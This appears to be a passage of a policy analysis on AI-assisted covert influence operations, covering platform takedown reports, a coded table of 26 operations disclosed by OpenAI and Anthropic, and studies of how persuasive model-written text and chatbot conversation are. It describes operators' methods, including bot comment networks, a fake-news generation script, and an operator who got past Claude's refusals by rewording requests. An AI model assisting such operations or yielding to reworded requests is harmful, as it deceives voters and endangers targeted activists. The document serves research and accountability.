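The largest of the 12 networks had 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and also operated on TikTok, X and its own websites. Meta linked it to people in Israel and thinks they worked for several clients, but does not name the operators or the clients.

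The operators set up Pages and Instagram accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations, activists and civic groups. They then connected a commercial AI service to clusters of automated accounts, which commented on the main accounts' posts. The AI service tailored each comment to the post. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". The comments made the posts look popular, which helps posts reach more people.

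Meta lists the countries the network targeted but not the languages it used. Before France's 2026 municipal elections, the operators criticised candidates and spread claims about the "Islamization" of France. They also ran anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim campaigns in Britain and Australia, attacked the governments of Iran and Angola, and published partisan material in Togo and Gabon. A small cluster of bots commented on New York's mayoral race. Some of the anti-Muslim material might have broken Meta's rules on hateful content, but Meta doesn't cite those rules as grounds for removal.

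About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. No more than about 1,000 of them could be the network's own Instagram accounts. The rest may have been real people or fake followers bought elsewhere, and some may have followed only the commenting bots. The operators spent only $100 on advertising, so they evidently relied on the fake comments to spread their posts.

Instagram may have been an easier platform for this than others. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia, tested how well platforms resist purchased engagement. Within 72 hours, its test posts on Instagram received more than three times the expected number of fake comments. Its posts on X received about 25 per cent of the expected number, those on YouTube 21 per cent and those on TikTok none.

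Meta says only that it found the Israeli network while investigating suspected coordinated behaviour "in the region". Outsiders can't tell from this what first alerted Meta to the operators or how long the accounts had been running.

### YouTube, TikTok and X

Google publishes far more cases than Meta but gives far less detail about each. The entries in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) add up to 18,524 YouTube channels terminated between April and June, about half of them in one Chinese network. PPC Land's *Google terminates over 18,500 channels in Q3 2025 influence operations* gives a similar total, 18,532, for the third quarter of 2025. Google also blocks some websites from appearing in Google News.

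A typical entry in Google's bulletin gives the number of channels, the language, sometimes a country, and whom the campaign supported or criticised. The stated reason for removal is always involvement in a coordinated influence operation. Google doesn't mention generated text or video there, so readers can't use its figures to estimate how many of the campaigns relied on a language model.

TikTok reports covert networks separately from its much larger totals for fake accounts. Around the Philippine midterm elections of 2025, it removed three networks that had created fake accounts "to amplify narratives favouring certain politicians", according to South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections*. In the second quarter of 2026, it removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the United States and blocked nearly 65 million spam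 accounts, according to Hutchinson's *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (2026). Antipov complains in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* (2026) that TikTok's reports contain huge numbers for spam and fake likes but almost nothing precise about the effects of influence operations.

TikTok has also announced plans for a test to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance or medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*).

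X announced in October 2026 that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia before the American midterms (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). According to *X suspende más de 13 mil cuentas vinculadas a presuntas operaciones* (El Imparcial, 2026), the accounts were fake profiles posting about politicians from across the political spectrum, and X didn't say how many came from each country. X has reported a much larger figure for manipulation and spam overall, telling British MPs that it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 (Cluley, 2026, *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year*).

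### Whether slant alone is ever enough

None of the four companies gives slant as the reason for any of these takedowns. Google's removals in South Korea are probably the clearest evidence that the companies' stated reasons are the real ones. In May 2026, shortly before local elections, Google terminated 367 Korean-language channels. Its entries describe 195 of them as critical of the government, 151 as supportive and 21 as both. 김 (2026) explains in *구글, 韓 정치 유튜브 449개 폐쇄⋯"여론조작 정황* that Google considered the channels to be coordinated accounts posing as individuals acting spontaneously.

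Meta has even removed accounts that promoted accurate journalism, because their operators used false identities. ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, worked with a Russian public relations firm on a campaign that promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Kremlin envoy. The campaign also asked Americans in surveys whether they viewed him favourably. In its wider polling, it often asked leading questions and then advertised the answers as if they were trustworthy statistics. Meta removed 144 accounts, Pages and groups for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, although an American who shared the same Reuters article under their own name would have broken no rule.

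Platforms also have content rules, which can apply to political material from anyone. TikTok removed more than 45,000 videos under its election-integrity policies in the months before Israel's October 2026 election, and separately removed 1,431 accounts that impersonated candidates and officials, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *TikTok removes 45,000 videos in crackdown on pro-Iran election interference* (2026). Those policies cover a video's content. The total doesn't show how many of the videos contained falsehoods and how many were merely one-sided, so TikTok may have removed some slanted material. The policies don't ban slant, so removing a video for it would be a mistake or a very broad reading of them.

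TikTok's planned test for AI-generated spam could come closer to such a ban, depending on how TikTok defines spam. Someone who uses a model to publish 30 videos a day about a sincerely held opinion might look much like someone running an influence operation.

### Production on one side, distribution on the other

The platforms can see accounts, followers and payments, while the AI companies can see prompts and drafts. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI and Meta each had records of only part of the operation. OpenAI knew what the operators had asked ChatGPT to write and passed information to Meta. Meta then found invented analysts on Instagram, with generated photographs and videos of them speaking to camera. It could also see that the operators had paid for advertisements in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzals.

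Even AI companies often see only part of how the content is produced. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. When operators run an open-weight model on their own servers, as CopyCop very likely does, no AI company sees the prompts. Social media platforms may then be the only companies that can see any of the operation.

The division is only partial, because Meta and Google both run platforms and make language models, and X's owner also has an AI company. In principle, each could match a suspicious prompt to a post on its own platform, but an operator can avoid this by using another company's model. Meta's August report covers misuse of Meta's own assistant in a chapter about hacking, and the report doesn't name the AI service behind the Israeli network's comments.

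Companies partly make up for these gaps by exchanging leads. Google credits Meta with a tip about two Hungarian domains, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) with tips about pro-Russian sites in Bulgaria and Romania. But these tips are voluntary. OpenAI published its findings on the data centre campaign in June 2026, and X did not announce the related bot farm until August.

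### Slower reports and less data

Meta published threat reports every quarter until May 2025. Its list of reports shows the next in December 2025, covering two quarters, and another in March 2026. The following one appeared on 27 August, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026). Meta now calls the reports semiannual. The longer gap matters most around elections. Meta removed the network aimed at Hungary before Hungarians voted in April 2026, but its August report came out more than four months after the vote.

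Other reporting has continued or expanded. Google still publishes quarterly, and its bulletin for April to June appeared on 31 July. TikTok began publishing separate reports on influence campaigns in 2024 and said it might release them closer to the takedowns, according to The Boston Globe (2024). NATO StratCom COE found platform reporting inconsistent overall but singled out TikTok for publishing detailed information. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, issued its fourth annual threat report in 2026. According to a summary by the American Social Science Research Council, the EEAS counted 10,500 channels and websites and attributed 29 per cent of incidents to Russia and 6 per cent to China. The summary also describes AI-generated text as routine.

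Researchers have lost some of the data they used to check such reports. In October 2022 Twitter gave a group of outside researchers the posts from six networks aimed at the American midterms, three linked to China and three to Iran. Elon Musk bought the company the next day, DiResta recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. By 2026, Darren Linvill had to check X's claims about the bot farm against an archive of suspended accounts. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which let journalists and researchers follow how public posts spread. Its replacement is open only to approved researchers. Meta still publishes technical indicators from the networks it removes. In the EU, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data from the largest platforms since October 2025.

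The American government has cut back more sharply. The State Department's Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024 after Congress declined to renew its mandate, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut its successor the following April. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Among universities, Clemson's team has kept working, but the Stanford Internet Observatory lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional investigations. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the group.

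### The charge of censorship

Supporters of the cuts argue that officials used the threat of foreign influence to suppress Americans' lawful speech. A platform that depends on the government's goodwill may treat an official's request as an order, even if the official has no power to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg gave this argument some support in August 2024, when he wrote to Congress that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressured Meta to remove posts about Covid-19, including satire.

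Critics also accused the Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy", a charge that DiResta, who used to work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, disputes. The center had given money to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rated several conservative American sites as high risks for advertisers. The index said the center's money had paid for other work. Critics made a similar complaint about Stanford, whose researchers and their partners reported Americans' posts to the platforms during the 2020 election. The platforms took no action on most of those posts. Bondi and Gabbard's reasons for the cuts also included other priorities and duplicated work.

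These complaints are strongest when officials or their grantees judge what people say. Slanted content increases the danger, because an official who calls a one-sided but accurate post "foreign disinformation" may be describing a view that many citizens hold. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the Biden administration's contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs had not shown that the contacts caused their injuries. The Court did not decide whether the contacts were lawful.

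The case against the cuts is that tracing a hidden foreign operator doesn't require anyone to judge whether a post is acceptable, and the government can learn who pays for an operation from intelligence that no platform has. *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that the loss of staff and dedicated centres has left the government underprepared. It notes that the administration made these cuts while warning about foreign disinformation during the conflict with Iran.

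DiResta adds that outside researchers could compare several platforms and sometimes disagreed with a company's account of its own takedown. They could also show that an alarming network had reached nobody, as Linvill did with the data centre posts. People who worry about censorship should want that work to continue, because exaggerated foreign threats make it easier to dismiss domestic opponents.

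On balance, the censorship charge justifies strict limits on officials who ask platforms to remove posts, but it is a weak reason to stop investigating who runs covert networks. Rules about behaviour don't fully remove the worry about censorship, because a company still has to decide which accounts are genuine. In May 2026 Google terminated 157 channels linked to the United States that supported one American party and criticised another. Google's bulletin didn't identify the parties or the channels, so outsiders can't use it to check whether a covert campaign or enthusiastic supporters ran the channels.

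## How many disclosed operations relied on text that broke no rule

Google says almost nothing about the text on the channels it terminates, but OpenAI and Anthropic have their users' prompts and drafts and usually describe them. By a rough count, 23 of 26 operations in those two companies' reports since the start of 2025 used at least some text that an honest user could have published under their own name, but only 10 seem to have used no other kind of text.

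### The cases and the coding rules

Six of the operations come from OpenAI's June 2025 report and two from its October 2025 report. Four come from its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), two from its June 2026 report, one from its account of the International Burke Institute and two from its report on "false fronts". Anthropic disclosed the other nine in September 2026.

The count leaves out OpenAI's February 2025 report, Anthropic's 2025 reports and everything Google has published about misuse of its own models. For example, the operation with a hundred moderate personas that Anthropic disclosed in April 2025 would probably add one to the ten.

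The "Text allowed?" column covers text the model wrote for the public. "Yes" means the company describes no such text that would break a content rule if an ordinary user had requested and signed it. "Partly" means the company describes some text that would break a rule and some that would not. "No" means the public text it describes was fabricated.

The next column covers fabricated content, forgery and the impersonation of real people or organisations, whether or not the operation used a model to produce them. The column excludes invented personas and outlets because nearly every operation has them.

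If a company calls material false without saying how much of it was, the entry is "Partly". If a company mentions no fabrication, the entry is "None described", though there may have been some.

| Operation | Disclosed | Text allowed? | Fabrication, forgery or impersonation | Other uses of the model | Breakout category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sneer Review (China) | June 2025 | Partly | False claim that an activist appeared in a pornographic film | Performance review | 3, if engagement was real |
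| High Five (Philippines) | June 2025 | Yes | None described | Analysis of posts, sales pitches | 2 |
| VAGue Focus (China) | June 2025 | Partly | None described | Translation, questions about hacking tools | 2 |
| Helgoland Bite (Russia) | June 2025 | Yes | None described | Translation, research on activists | 2 |
| Uncle Spam (China) | June 2025 | Yes | None described | Logos, code to collect personal data | 2 |
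| STORM-2035 (Iran) | June 2025 | Yes | None described | None described | 1 |
| Stop News (Russia) | October 2025 | Yes | Fictional partnerships with real websites | Translation, prompts for video models | 2 |
| Nine-emdash Line (China) | October 2025 | Partly | Claim that the Philippine president took drugs | Research, advice on gaining followers | 2 |
| Trolling Stone (several countries) | February 2026 | Yes | None described | Translation, staff instructions | 4 |
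| No Bell (Russia) | February 2026 | Yes | None described | Prompts for an image model | 4 |
| Fish Food (Russia) | February 2026 | Yes | None described | Plans for covert campaigns in Africa | 3 |
| "Cyber special operations" (China) | February 2026 | No public text | Forged court papers, fake obituary | Editing of status reports | Not rated |
| Data Center Bandwagon (China) | June 2026 | Yes | None described | Code, editing of work reports | Not rated |
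| Tech and Tariffs (China) | June 2026 | Partly | False data-theft claims by linked accounts | Work reports, design of a monitoring system | 1 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | August 2026 | Yes | Research credited to the wrong scholars | Logos, summaries of Telegram channels | 3 |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | October 2026 | No | Forged email, faked recordings | Internal reports | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | October 2026 | Yes | None described | Letters to editors | 4 (comments 2) |
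| GTG-04001 (Radio Lengo Songo) | September 2026 | Partly | Forged government letters | Contracts, scoring of staff | 4 |
| GTG-54002 (LKM Company) | September 2026 | Partly | Stories that Anthropic calls fabricated | Formatting for automatic publication | 2 |
| GTG-84005 (Malaysia) | September 2026 | Partly | Dossiers of invented allegations | Software for fake accounts and voter targeting | 2 |
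| GTG-24015 (Russian state media) | September 2026 | Partly | Invented claims about Moldova's president | Translation | Not rated |
| GTG-34001 (Iran) | September 2026 | Partly | False claims credited to real think tanks | Manuals, target databases | 3 |
| GTG-54006 (Bangladesh) | September 2026 | No | Invented news stories | Prompts for image models | 3 |
| GTG-84006 (Iranian exiles) | September 2026 | Partly | Cloned account of a real activist | Profiles of people in Iran | 2 |
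| GTG-54004 (Kenya) | September 2026 | Yes | None described | Shop advertising | 1 |
| GTG-84002 (United Arab Emirates) | September 2026 | Yes | Copied identity of a real organisation | Files on lawmakers and UN experts | 3 |

Some of these entries are arguable. The Burke Institute gets a "Yes" for its text because ChatGPT wrote only promotional posts and ordinary political comment, while the false attributions were on the website. Fortune (2026) found two listed experts who had died before the institute was founded. The Emirati case also gets a "Yes" because Anthropic identifies no false statement in the testimony and reports written by Claude, although there was deception about whose they were.

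### Totals, and totals by reach

In 13 of the 26 operations, all the public text the company describes would have been allowed. In ten others, some of it would have been. Two operations used the model to write fabricated public text, and the remaining one did not use it to write anything for the public.

| Breakout category | Operations | All text allowed | All text allowed and no fabrication described | Some fabrication, forgery or impersonation |
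| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Not rated | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 26 | 13 | 10 | 15 |

VAGue Focus is in neither of the last two columns. Its operators invented a consultancy instead of impersonating a real one, but they had ChatGPT translate offers to pay for classified documents.

Slanted text is therefore the most common element in these operations, but most of them combined it with something worse. The count of ten is fairly stable. A stricter counting rule would exclude Uncle Spam, which invented a veterans' group, and No Bell, which invented an academic with a doctorate from a real university, leaving eight. A looser one would add Stop News, whose fictional partnerships date from 2024, and also LKM Company, if by "fabricated" Anthropic mainly meant that the outlets were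 fake. The total would then be 12, still under half.

The bigger uncertainty comes from which company's reports are counted. Nine of the 17 operations OpenAI disclosed used only slanted text, compared with one of the nine Anthropic disclosed. OpenAI has reported many small groups of commenters, whereas Anthropic says it has found "larger, more sophisticated operations" since its first report. Larger operations have more parts, so at least one is more likely to involve a forgery.

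Each Breakout category contains too few operations for percentages to mean much. Still, three of the five operations in Category Four or above relied only on slanted text, and all three reached that level by placing articles in real news outlets. Editors routinely publish one-sided opinion pieces, so they have little reason to reject another. The only operation in Category Five depended on a forgery.

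### Slanted text at both ends of the scale

OpenAI traced No Bell to a single ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, whose user wrote long articles about African politics. Many of them appeared on African news sites under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline and no credible evidence that he exists. A photograph said to show him matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

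One article argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team, but an editor who read only the article could not have known that.

The people behind Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. They worked from several countries, including Pakistan and Armenia, and generated articles in Argentinian Spanish along with comments praising Rudnev or attacking the courts. When *Rolling Stone*'s Argentinian edition ran a critical profile of him, they complained about it under the magazine's posts on music. Some regional news outlets published the generated articles.

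Some of their prompts asked for text that would meet Meta's guidelines, which is unusually direct evidence that operators try to stay within content rules. In most of the other cases, the text may have complied because the operators wanted nothing more extreme.

High Five used the same kind of text to much less effect. OpenAI connected it to Comm&Sense, a Philippine marketing company. The operators generated thousands of comments, each no longer than ten words, that mostly praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or criticised his vice-president, Sara Duterte. None of the comments OpenAI found received more than nine replies, likes or shares. The operators wanted to flood the comment sections of news outlets, but they posted only several hundred of the about 23,000 comments under one post.

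Fish Food, which OpenAI linked to the Russian Telegram network Rybar, offers a better comparison because a single prompt produced all seven tweets. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the size of the account probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

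### The Bangladeshi fake-news pipeline

GTG-54006 is the clearest counterexample to the idea that operators mainly need compliant text. According to Anthropic, one person in Bangladesh's Gaibandha District used 29 Claude accounts in turn to invent news in Bengali. The operator's program, "fake_news_3.py", requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 picture prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 picture prompts, or about 100 batches.

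The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. They accused its opponents, including student protest leaders and the interim government, of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded the work.

The operator described the stories as "fake news", wanted them "hot and aggressive", and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The operator converted each batch Claude wrote into audio and video for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. The intended viewers were rural Awami League supporters with limited literacy. A second program queued videos for YouTube well in advance, so the operation needed little daily attention.

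This text would break the rules no matter who signed it. Slant alone would also have been less useful to the operator, because a slanted rewrite needs a real event that fits the message, while an operator willing to invent events can put new scandals in every batch.

It is less clear how many people saw the videos. Anthropic put the operation in Category Three because it found matching videos on several channels and accounts across the three platforms. But it could not identify the channels that published the entire output, and it found no evidence of an audience beyond those accounts. Category Three normally requires content to spread through several communities on each platform, so the rating seems high.

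### The Malaysian election platform

GTG-84005 was a commercial product, and slanted text was only one of its features. Anthropic traced it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company behind the fake news site Malaysia Pulse. The operator presented the product as a tool for countering disinformation, but advertised it in its own documents as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

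The operator used Claude to build most of the system. One part combined census figures, election results and millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with a focus on race, religion and royalty. Another ran about 1,000 fake X accounts, which it kept active for a while before use so they would look real. A dashboard let the user set how many artificial views each target would get, and Anthropic saw a request for one million on the prime minister's account.

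Malaysia Pulse supplied the slanted text, and most of its rewritten articles would probably pass a content check. The dossiers of invented allegations against civil-society groups and an opposition politician would fail one. Claude researched the allegations and found nothing to support them.

Claude refused some of the work. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly described a psychological operation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. This is a good reason to code operations by what they produced rather than by how the requests read, since milder wording in a request doesn't make a defamatory dossier more acceptable.

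Anthropic rated the platform Category Two. The dashboards recorded millions of views for one senior official, but those figures came from the operator's own software, and artificial views don't come from voters. The operator also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no sign that it got one.

### Operations run for Iran, its exiled opposition and the Emirates

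In GTG-34001, Anthropic banned three accounts that it tied to Iranian state propaganda institutions: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, an Islamic Propaganda Office that worked from a seminary in Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. One user said that the role of cultural attachés should be "not to be the narrator, but the director". The users had Claude write manuals, campaign plans, persona systems and target lists, and turn government bulletins into posts in six languages that seemed to come from independent writers.

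Much of that would count as slanted text. But during the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the operators also attributed false claims to the research institutions CSIS, Brookings and RAND, and one operator wrote in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesperson. The Mashhad group paid to promote its content on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic rated the case Category Three.

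The people behind GTG-84006 opposed the same government. Anthropic linked them to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, and found that at least four worked for its official media. They had a shared AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware they were talking to an AI. The group also collected material from more than 500 social media channels to build profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories.

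This operation also published slanted posts, which at first did not name the MEK so that they would look neutral. Anthropic rated it Category Two, the same grade as High Five. The scale measures how far content spreads, so it does not account for the danger to an Iranian who discusses politics with a stranger posing as a friend.

GTG-84002 comes closest to combining innocent text with a stolen identity. Anthropic linked it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. One person used Claude to run a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, with about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. Claude also wrote testimony on Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and was told not to mention the Emirates in either speech.

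A Sudanese witness could have given the same speech honestly, but a government with a stake in the conflict had commissioned this one. Anthropic is inconsistent about whether anyone gave the speeches. In its list of trends, it describes testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its account of the case, it says it could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three.

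### What OpenAI meant by a "meaningful share"

In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that "a meaningful share of threat activity" was in the "gray zone" of requests that can be innocent or abusive. That category is much broader than slanted but permissible text, and OpenAI gave no number for the share, so this is not an estimate of how much misuse consists of such text.

The "threat activity" included hacking, scams and government surveillance as well as influence operations. OpenAI explicitly applied the term to Korean-speaking hackers, whose requests included help with browser extensions and cryptocurrency software.

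Only two of the report's case studies were influence operations. Stop News, which generated articles and video scripts praising Russia's role in Africa, fits the description well. Nine-emdash Line fits only in part, because although its posts about Vietnam's environmental record might have passed as ordinary criticism, it also claimed that the Philippine president had been caught taking drugs, alongside a video that his government had denounced as fake.

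OpenAI's statement therefore doesn't show that slanted political writing is the main form of misuse.

### Which way the sample leans

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic described nine, and a cloned activist or a secretly commissioned UN speech makes a more striking case study than a marketer's praise for an energy minister. This selection probably makes slant-only operations look rarer than they are. OpenAI's interest in data centres has the opposite effect, but only for one or two cases.

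Slant-only operations are also the hardest to notice. Many operators in the table gave themselves away by asking for something other than slanted text. The Sneer Review operators had ChatGPT write a performance review that described how they had set up the operation, and the High Five operators asked for sales pitches. People in at least five of the operations used ChatGPT to write or edit internal reports. Tips from other companies exposed several more operations, including No Bell, Uncle Spam and the Kenyan tweets.

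An operator who asked only for short, mild opinion pieces, kept the paperwork elsewhere and posted carefully would look like any other customer. Missing such operators also lowers the slant-only total, perhaps by a lot, but nobody can estimate how many are missed. For the same reason, the table probably overstates how often operators use models for planning and office work.

Open-weight models probably raise the share of disclosed operations that relied on slanted text within the rules, because operators who want forgeries or abuse have the strongest reason to leave a service that refuses them. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, carried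 out without ChatGPT.

The user's reports described 300 operators in one province, experiments with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen, forged court documents, and a fake obituary for a living dissident. All of this is one row in the table, and OpenAI saw it only because someone wanted help with the writing. CopyCop is a partial exception to the pattern, since it very likely runs its own models but mostly publishes rewritten news. So some slanted text is missing from the table too. The total number of operations is certainly too low, but it is less clear how the missing operations affect the share that relied on text that broke no rule.

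Companies can also miss fabrication in the operations they do describe. OpenAI first rated Stop News Category Three because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Other researchers and VIGINUM, France's agency against foreign digital interference, later found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content to the sites. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category Two. Some operations marked "None described" may also have involved fabrication that nobody has found yet, in which case the count of ten would be too high.

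The count also depends on what is treated as one case. Anthropic treats four Russian state-media accounts as one case and three Iranian accounts as another. If each account were counted separately, some of the Russian ones would probably join the slant-only group. One operator can also appear more than once. OpenAI linked the commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to people OpenAI had banned in 2024, under the name "A2Z".

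Counting operations also gives LKM Company's 8,913 articles the same weight as the hundred or so from Bogus Bylines. In a count of articles, LKM Company's would far outnumber the Bangladeshi operator's 300 invented stories, and the result would depend largely on what share of LKM Company's articles were true, which is unknown.

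## Whether slanted text changes minds

The effect of LKM Company's 8,913 articles depends on how many people read them and what those people thought afterwards. The articles could outnumber every known fabrication and still matter less than one forged email. The best evidence that permitted text can do more damage than banned text comes from a study of vaccine stories on Facebook in early 2021, which was unrelated to language models.

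### The doctor in the *Chicago Tribune*

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published the study in *Science* in 2024. They wanted to know which stories had done more to put Americans off Covid-19 vaccines: falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged, or unflagged stories, often accurate, that still made vaccination look dangerous. They calculated each story's impact as

impact = change in vaccination intentions per view × number of views

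To estimate the first factor, the researchers ran survey experiments with 18,725 participants, then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links that had circulated on Facebook. The best predictor of a story's effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines endanger health, according to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*. The second factor came from Facebook's viewing data.

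Flagged falsehoods reached few people, though they did more damage per view than unflagged stories. According to *Study*, a report from the American infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, more than 50 million Facebook users, over a fifth of the American total, saw a single unflagged *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting the vaccine. The article drew more than six times as many views as all the flagged content combined.

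Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that, across all the links, flagged falsehoods lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user, while unflagged sceptical content lowered them by 2.28 points. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* quotes their conclusion that the flagged material was "46 times less impactful".

The doctor did die, and health officials were investigating. The headline misled people because it left out how many healthy people die in any two weeks without a vaccine. A moderator could not have removed it without also removing legitimate news.

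The formula also applies to machine-written political content, but the figure of 46 does not. The *Tribune* already had readers, while LKM Company's seventy sites had hardly any. Facebook also limits the spread of stories that fact-checkers flag, so moderation was probably part of the reason few people saw falsehoods. In the influence operations that researchers know about, falsehoods have often reached more people than slanted news. CopyCop's invented stories, for example, spread much further than its rewritten news. And in early 2021 many people were still making up their minds about a new vaccine, whereas most voters have already chosen a party.

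### Articles and short messages

An early test of machine-written propaganda used GPT-3, a model that is now very old. Josh Goldstein, who also led the 2023 forecast, published it with a different team in 2024. They took articles from real covert campaigns, had GPT-3 write new ones making the same points, and showed them to more than 8,000 Americans. About 24 per cent of people who read no article agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 44 per cent who read GPT-3's version. Some of the claims were false, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of slant. The DCWeekly survey later found a similar match between machine-written and human-written articles.

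In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) mainly studied conversations, but they also had some British participants read a 200-word message from a model. On a 100-point scale of agreement, talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than reading its message, or 41 per cent more. The message alone must therefore have moved them about 7 points, and the figures for a newer model, GPT-4.5, imply nearly the same. This is an average shift, so it doesn't show how many readers changed sides. Most may have moved from, say, 40 to 47 and stayed mildly opposed.

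Seven points is a lot for 200 words, though a skilled person could probably have done as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites several studies in which models matched human experts at writing persuasive static text. An operator who uses a model mostly gains more text and better English.

Researchers disagree about whether conversation makes a message more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than one generic message. The result from Hackenburg and colleagues deserves more weight, because detecting a difference of three points takes many participants and they had far more than most experiments.

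### Conversations full of facts

The largest effects on opinion appear in conversation, but few of the operations that companies have disclosed held real conversations with the public. The Iranian exiles' cloned activist did, and the hundred moderate personas replied to strangers.

Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The typical conversation lasted nine minutes and shifted agreement by about 9 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

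The models were most persuasive when they made the most checkable claims. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than storytelling or moral appeals did, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The instruction to use facts also made the models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time under that instruction, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, with nearly 30 per cent of claims inaccurate.

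An operator wouldn't need a leading company's model to do this. The team took a small version of Llama, the open-weight family that CopyCop probably uses, and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts for each reply. This raised the Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Voters in the middle of a presidential campaign were harder to persuade. In a *Nature* study led by Hause Lin, about 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the typical effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100 and reports that about a third of it lasted a month. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points in about six minutes, roughly four times the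 effect of an average political advertisement.

Lin's team also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, and support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Few people have thought much about psychedelics policy or auctions of power capacity. If influence operations can change minds, they are more likely to do so on subjects like these than on Trump.

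The advantage of models over people also depends on length. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that models moved people 4.6 points further than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. The models' replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, whereas the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A comment under a news story has no room for 294 words, and neither does a tweet, so the Kenyan marketer's tweets could not have benefited from this advantage.

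### Whether the facts have to be true

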